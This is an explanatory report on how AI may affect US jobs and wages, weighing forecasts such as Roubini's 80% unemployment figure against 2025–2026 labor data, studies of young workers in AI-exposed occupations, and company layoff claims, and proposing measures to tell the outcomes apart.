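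Average wages also depend on how easily the economy can add capital, such as computers and data centers. If investors supplied as much capital as needed without requiring a higher return, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 30% higher than without AI. If capital were hard to expand, its owners would collect more of the gains, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI. Capital usually becomes easier to expand over time, which is a reason for optimism about 2050 if people can still do some work that machines can't.

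Full automation removes that condition. Suppose a machine can do an hour of anyone's work for $20. Employers would have no reason to pay a person more than $20 for the same work, and if the machine's cost fell to $2, so would the most a person could earn. Machines would also make many of the things people buy cheaper, but land and energy might not get cheaper, and $2 an hour might not pay the rent. A minimum wage above $2 would eliminate even that job, unless the customer wanted a human.

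Employment could also fall because people with enough income from investments or the government choose to retire early, study longer or not work at all. Musk compares work in such a future to growing vegetables at home, which some people enjoy even though buying them is easier. Participation would fall sharply, but few of those who left would want their jobs back.

In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is about the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. A family with large investments could choose to stop working, but a laid-off office manager with little savings would need a new job or government payments.

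Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, has made the most extreme forecast for 2050. BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg in a November 2026 interview that unemployment of 80% was possible by then "unless we all become superintelligent". He had given the same figure earlier in the year. He expects demand for labor to rise at first, as companies build data centers, and to collapse later. In July he forecast annual economic growth of up to 4% by the end of this decade, 6% by 2040 and 10% by 2050. Ma reports that he considers this outlook optimistic because governments could tax the winners and support everyone else.

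At today's participation rate, 80% unemployment would leave about 12 of every 100 adults employed. Official statistics would probably never show an unemployment rate that high, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. If nearly all of the unemployed stopped looking, the participation rate would fall to about 13% and the unemployment rate would be low, with the same 12 people employed. The economists in the institute's survey gave only about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Roubini's figure is a judgment about a world in which machines do almost everything, so its usefulness as a forecast depends on whether that happens by 2050.

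### Computing power, human service and policy

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the prospect of mass unemployment and sees adjusting to AI as the main difficulty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). Job losses might stay smaller than Amodei or Roubini expects, for several reasons.

A shortage of chips, data centers or electricity would slow AI's spread but would be less likely to reverse automation that has already happened. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of a task by more than half, so firms would give the work back to people only if the price of capital more than doubled relative to wages. In the model, that price rises by only about 30% relative to wages for cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues also expect the supply of computing equipment to respond fairly quickly, since investors around the world can finance it and companies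 can build it in a year or two.

Slow progress in robotics would help more, because it would leave jobs for displaced office workers to move into. But employment outside the cognitive occupations would eventually have to grow by nearly 40% to give everyone work in the extreme scenario. A one-third rise in pay would attract applicants to construction, transport and care work, but many would need training first, and some could not do the physical work.

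Some customers will also want a human teacher, nurse or musician even if a machine performs equally well. In a very rich economy, this preference could support many jobs. If national income were four times as large as today, spending 15% of it on services provided by people would cover today's entire wage bill. This is an argument against Roubini's 80% figure, but nobody knows whether people would spend this way once machines were cheaper and just as good.

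Governments can restrict how employers use AI, or let it spread and redistribute the gains. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that no government has responded to technological change with transfers on this scale, and that most regions hurt by Chinese imports were not compensated. Such transfers would protect incomes rather than jobs, and generous ones might lead more people to leave the labor force.

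### Who has taken up the warning

In July 2026, a group of economists and technology leaders warned of "large-scale job displacement" and urged governments, companies and the public to prepare (Bramwell 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have warned of mass unemployment, and Jerome Powell said it was possible while he was chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. His successor, Kevin Warsh, said in November 2026 that AI could cause widespread job losses even as it raised growth.

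The public seems to expect a milder outcome by 2030. In August 2026, the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, and thought a displaced worker would then need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with the normal three. The survey didn't ask for an unemployment forecast, but when the researchers ran people's answers through their model, the median unemployment rate was 4.6%.

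Since the Hollywood strikes of 2023, unions' demands have mostly been about the terms on which employers may use AI. Unions have paid less attention to total US employment.

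## What US labor data show so far, and what data could settle the question

US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Welcome to the new zero*). A year earlier, unemployment had been 4.5% (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

In November, 80.7% of prime-age people had a job (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). That matches the average for 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is close to the 80.6% of January 2020, just before the pandemic. Some prime-age people may have lost a job to AI, but the share who are employed hasn't fallen.

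Overall participation looks worse, falling from 62.5% in November 2025 to 61.8% a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Much of that drop comes from new population estimates, which the Bureau adopts each January without revising its older figures. The published figures show the labor force shrinking by about a million people over the year, but Berger's preferred series, an experimental one that corrects for the new estimates, shows it growing by 337,000. The Bureau's report *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a participation rate of 61.9% for October 2026, with little net change since January.

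### Weak job growth with low unemployment

"Breakeven" job growth is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. At 4% unemployment, that number is 96,000 if the labor force grows by 100,000 people a month, and zero if the labor force doesn't grow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose estimates Lichtenberg cites, put breakeven growth at about 250,000 jobs a month at its 2023 peak, 10,000 in July 2025 and slightly below zero in the last five months of 2025. Bank of America's estimate is about 20,000. Oxford Economics put it at 50,000 in August 2026 and expects it to reach zero in 2027.

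Lower immigration explains most of this change. The Dallas Fed estimates that about 55,000 more unauthorized immigrants left than arrived each month in the second half of 2025. Retirement also slows the growth of the labor force. When a bookkeeper retires and her firm doesn't replace her, employment falls by one and nobody becomes unemployed. The national totals would be the same whether the firm couldn't find anyone or now uses AI to do the bookkeeping.

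In November the labor force shrank by 178,000 people while the number of people with jobs rose by 22,000, so the number of unemployed fell by 200,000. Gould argues in *A weakening labor market*, an Economic Policy Institute commentary, that unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers left the labor force. Berger sees mostly monthly noise around a slow improvement, with 58,000 new jobs a month over the past half year. One month of data isn't enough to tell who is right. The labor force and unemployment figures come from a survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in employment in that survey statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000. Berger's job count comes from a separate survey of employers, where the threshold is about 122,000.

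A shortage of workers alone should push wages up quickly as employers compete for staff, but average hourly earnings grew by only 3.0% over the year, while inflation was near 4%. Demand for labor therefore seems to be weak as well. High interest rates could explain the weak demand even if AI had no effect.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an AI effect comes from ADP payroll records covering millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) ranked occupations by AI exposure and tracked employment in each age group. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since the spread of generative AI. The estimate controlled for shocks to whole firms, so a software company shrinking across the board would not count as evidence about AI. A November 2025 revision put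 the decline at 16% and found it mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

The latest version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), has data through June 2026. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

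The 19% is the gap in employment relative to less exposed peers, not the share of these young people who lost a job. If the peers' employment had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment among the more exposed young people had fallen by about 11%. If the peers' employment had grown by 25%, employment in the more exposed group would be slightly up. The 19% also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13%, because only the 13% controls for firms. Without that control, the gap was already about 15% in July 2025, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*.

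The researchers give several reasons for caution in the same article. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. The results also depend more on modeling choices once the researchers control for each firm's overall hiring. This last caveat matters most because the 13% and 16% estimates both used this control.

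Evidence from Denmark also casts doubt on whether AI is replacing junior staff. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, the firms using it should have cut back more than the others. Employers might instead be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, or the exposed occupations might share some other problem, such as a slowdown after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research center, likewise found no clear link between AI use and employment in the United States in October 2026.

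Recent graduates might be the first to suffer if firms stopped hiring beginners. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. This can still fit the Stanford result, because the survey counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café as employed.

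### Slower hiring rather than more layoffs

Unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers, according to *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary (Kaymak 2026). People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't leaving or losing jobs at a faster rate.

A simple formula shows how this raises unemployment. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

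u = s / (s + f)

When s is 1.25% and f is 30%, unemployment is 4.0%. If f falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 4.8% without any increase in layoffs.

AI is only part of the reason job searches have become slower. In *Aggregate or Structural*, a Richmond Fed brief, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job finding fell most among workers with steady job histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the national decline since mid-2023.

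These findings are compatible with steady national totals because the affected groups are small. In January 2026 the Dallas Fed reported that the share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labor force. Even if none of those affected had found other work, they would amount to less than 0.1% of the labor force, or about 140,000 people.

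Other results do conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment more than pay, but *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 where people used AI heavily, with no detectable change in employment. The effect was strongest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and absent among top earners. This pattern is odd for a technology used mostly for office work, and it may partly reflect the end of unusually fast pay growth for low-paid workers after the pandemic.

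The Danish result is the more serious conflict because most of the American studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without observing whether their employers use AI. If researchers who do observe adoption find no corresponding change in employment, the changes attributed to AI in the American studies may have another cause.

### What companies say about AI and layoffs

Companies' announcements about AI and jobs have a mixed record. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them within five years. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that IBM's total employment had grown because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

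Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring in late 2023 and soon said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Klarna's workforce still kept shrinking, from about 5,500 people in 2022 to under 3,000 by late 2025, although news reports treated the renewed recruiting as a reversal.

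In October 2025, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs and changed its explanation within days. Its head of human resources first wrote about how transformative AI was. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, then said that AI wasn't the reason, at least for now, and that the cuts were about the company's culture.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That monthly average is equal to 0.3% of the 1.6 million layoffs US employers made in September 2026.

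The count could be too high. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for the layoffs, since investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centers, in which case AI is a cause of the layoffs even if it does none of the work those employees did.

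But the count could also be too low, because some employers would rather not admit to replacing people with software, and a job that a company never fills doesn't produce a layoff. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have implied, mostly because firms hired less (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups suggest that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The decline also began when few firms made much use of generative AI.

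AI has caused few layoffs, but they can still do real harm to the workers affected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers laid off because of AI take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. The Stanford data show trouble mainly for the young. Both findings can be right, since young people may not get hired in the first place and older people may struggle to find work again after a layoff.

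### Why the national participation rate can't settle it

The surveyed economists' forecasts imply that AI will lower participation in 2030 by about half a percentage point, from 61.5% to 61.0%. Even if the 2030 rate does turn out to be 61.0%, estimates of AI's effect will depend on the baseline. The shortfall would be half a point from the slow-progress forecast of 61.5%, 1.4 points from the Congressional Budget Office's average of 62.4% for 2025–29, and zero if the rate would have been 61.0% without AI. The first two baselines differ by 0.9 points, nearly twice the effect that the economists' forecasts imply.

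A half-point change in the participation rate over four years would also be hard to detect from year to year. It averages only about 0.1 points a year, and a one-year change has to be about 0.4 points to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). The Bureau's new population estimates also disrupted the series in January 2026, just as many of the surveyed economists were making their forecasts. A forecaster who expected a decline from about 62.5% could appear to be right partly because the Bureau changed its population figures.

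Prime-age employment is a better guide, but a small effect could still go unnoticed. Half a point of national participation is about 1.4 million people. Even if all of them had been prime-age workers, the prime-age employment ratio would fall by only about one point, which is close to the 0.8 points it rose between 2022 and 2023. A fall to 76% or 77% in a growing economy would be very hard to explain by aging, immigration or chance. The ratio did fall further between January and April 2020, from 80.6% to 69.6%, but that was during a pandemic. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the national unemployment rate rises by eight points. If prime-age unemployment rose by as much, the ratio would fall by between six and seven points.

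The following measures could tell the two sides apart:

| Measure | If effects on total employment are small | If AI causes large job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Prime-age employment ratio | Stays near 80% outside recessions | Falls by several points without a recession |
| Job-finding rates by AI exposure | The gap stabilizes as people move to other occupations | The gap widens and spreads to experienced workers |
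| Employment matched to firms' AI use | Job losses at some firms are offset by hiring elsewhere | Firms that use AI most shrink, and others don't absorb the workers |
| Wages in exposed jobs | Keep pace with other wages, or fall behind only briefly | Fall steadily behind, even where employment holds up |
| Rehiring after the next recession | Total prime-age employment recovers | Exposed jobs don't return, and prime-age employment stays low |

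A firm's headcount alone is weak evidence about total employment, because a firm that adopts AI may take customers from its rivals and hire more people while they lay people off. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) addresses part of this problem with data from 41 countries. It separates two effects of AI, the extra demand for labor when a whole firm becomes more productive and the changes in what each type of worker does. Together, these could lead a firm to employ more people in total but fewer junior analysts.

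Routine jobs didn't come back after past recessions, but total employment recovered because people found other work. So if jobs exposed to AI disappear in the next recession, that will confirm displacement, which Goldman already expects, but not a lasting fall in employment. To show a lasting fall, total employment would have to stay low for longer than an ordinary slow recovery could explain.

All five require patience, since even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues differs little from the others through 2027. Slower job finding among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI would probably appear before a fall in prime-age employment, and it would be the more useful warning.

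Better reporting by firms could help with the third measure. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter on AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Since March 2025 New York State has asked employers filing mass layoff notices to tick a box if automation or AI played a part, and in the first months none of them did.

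Such reports would cover unfilled jobs, which layoff counts miss, but they would still depend on employers' own judgment of the cause. Researchers would learn more if firms reported which AI systems they use and for what tasks, and if the government let researchers match those answers to payroll tax records. They could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, without relying on executives' explanations.
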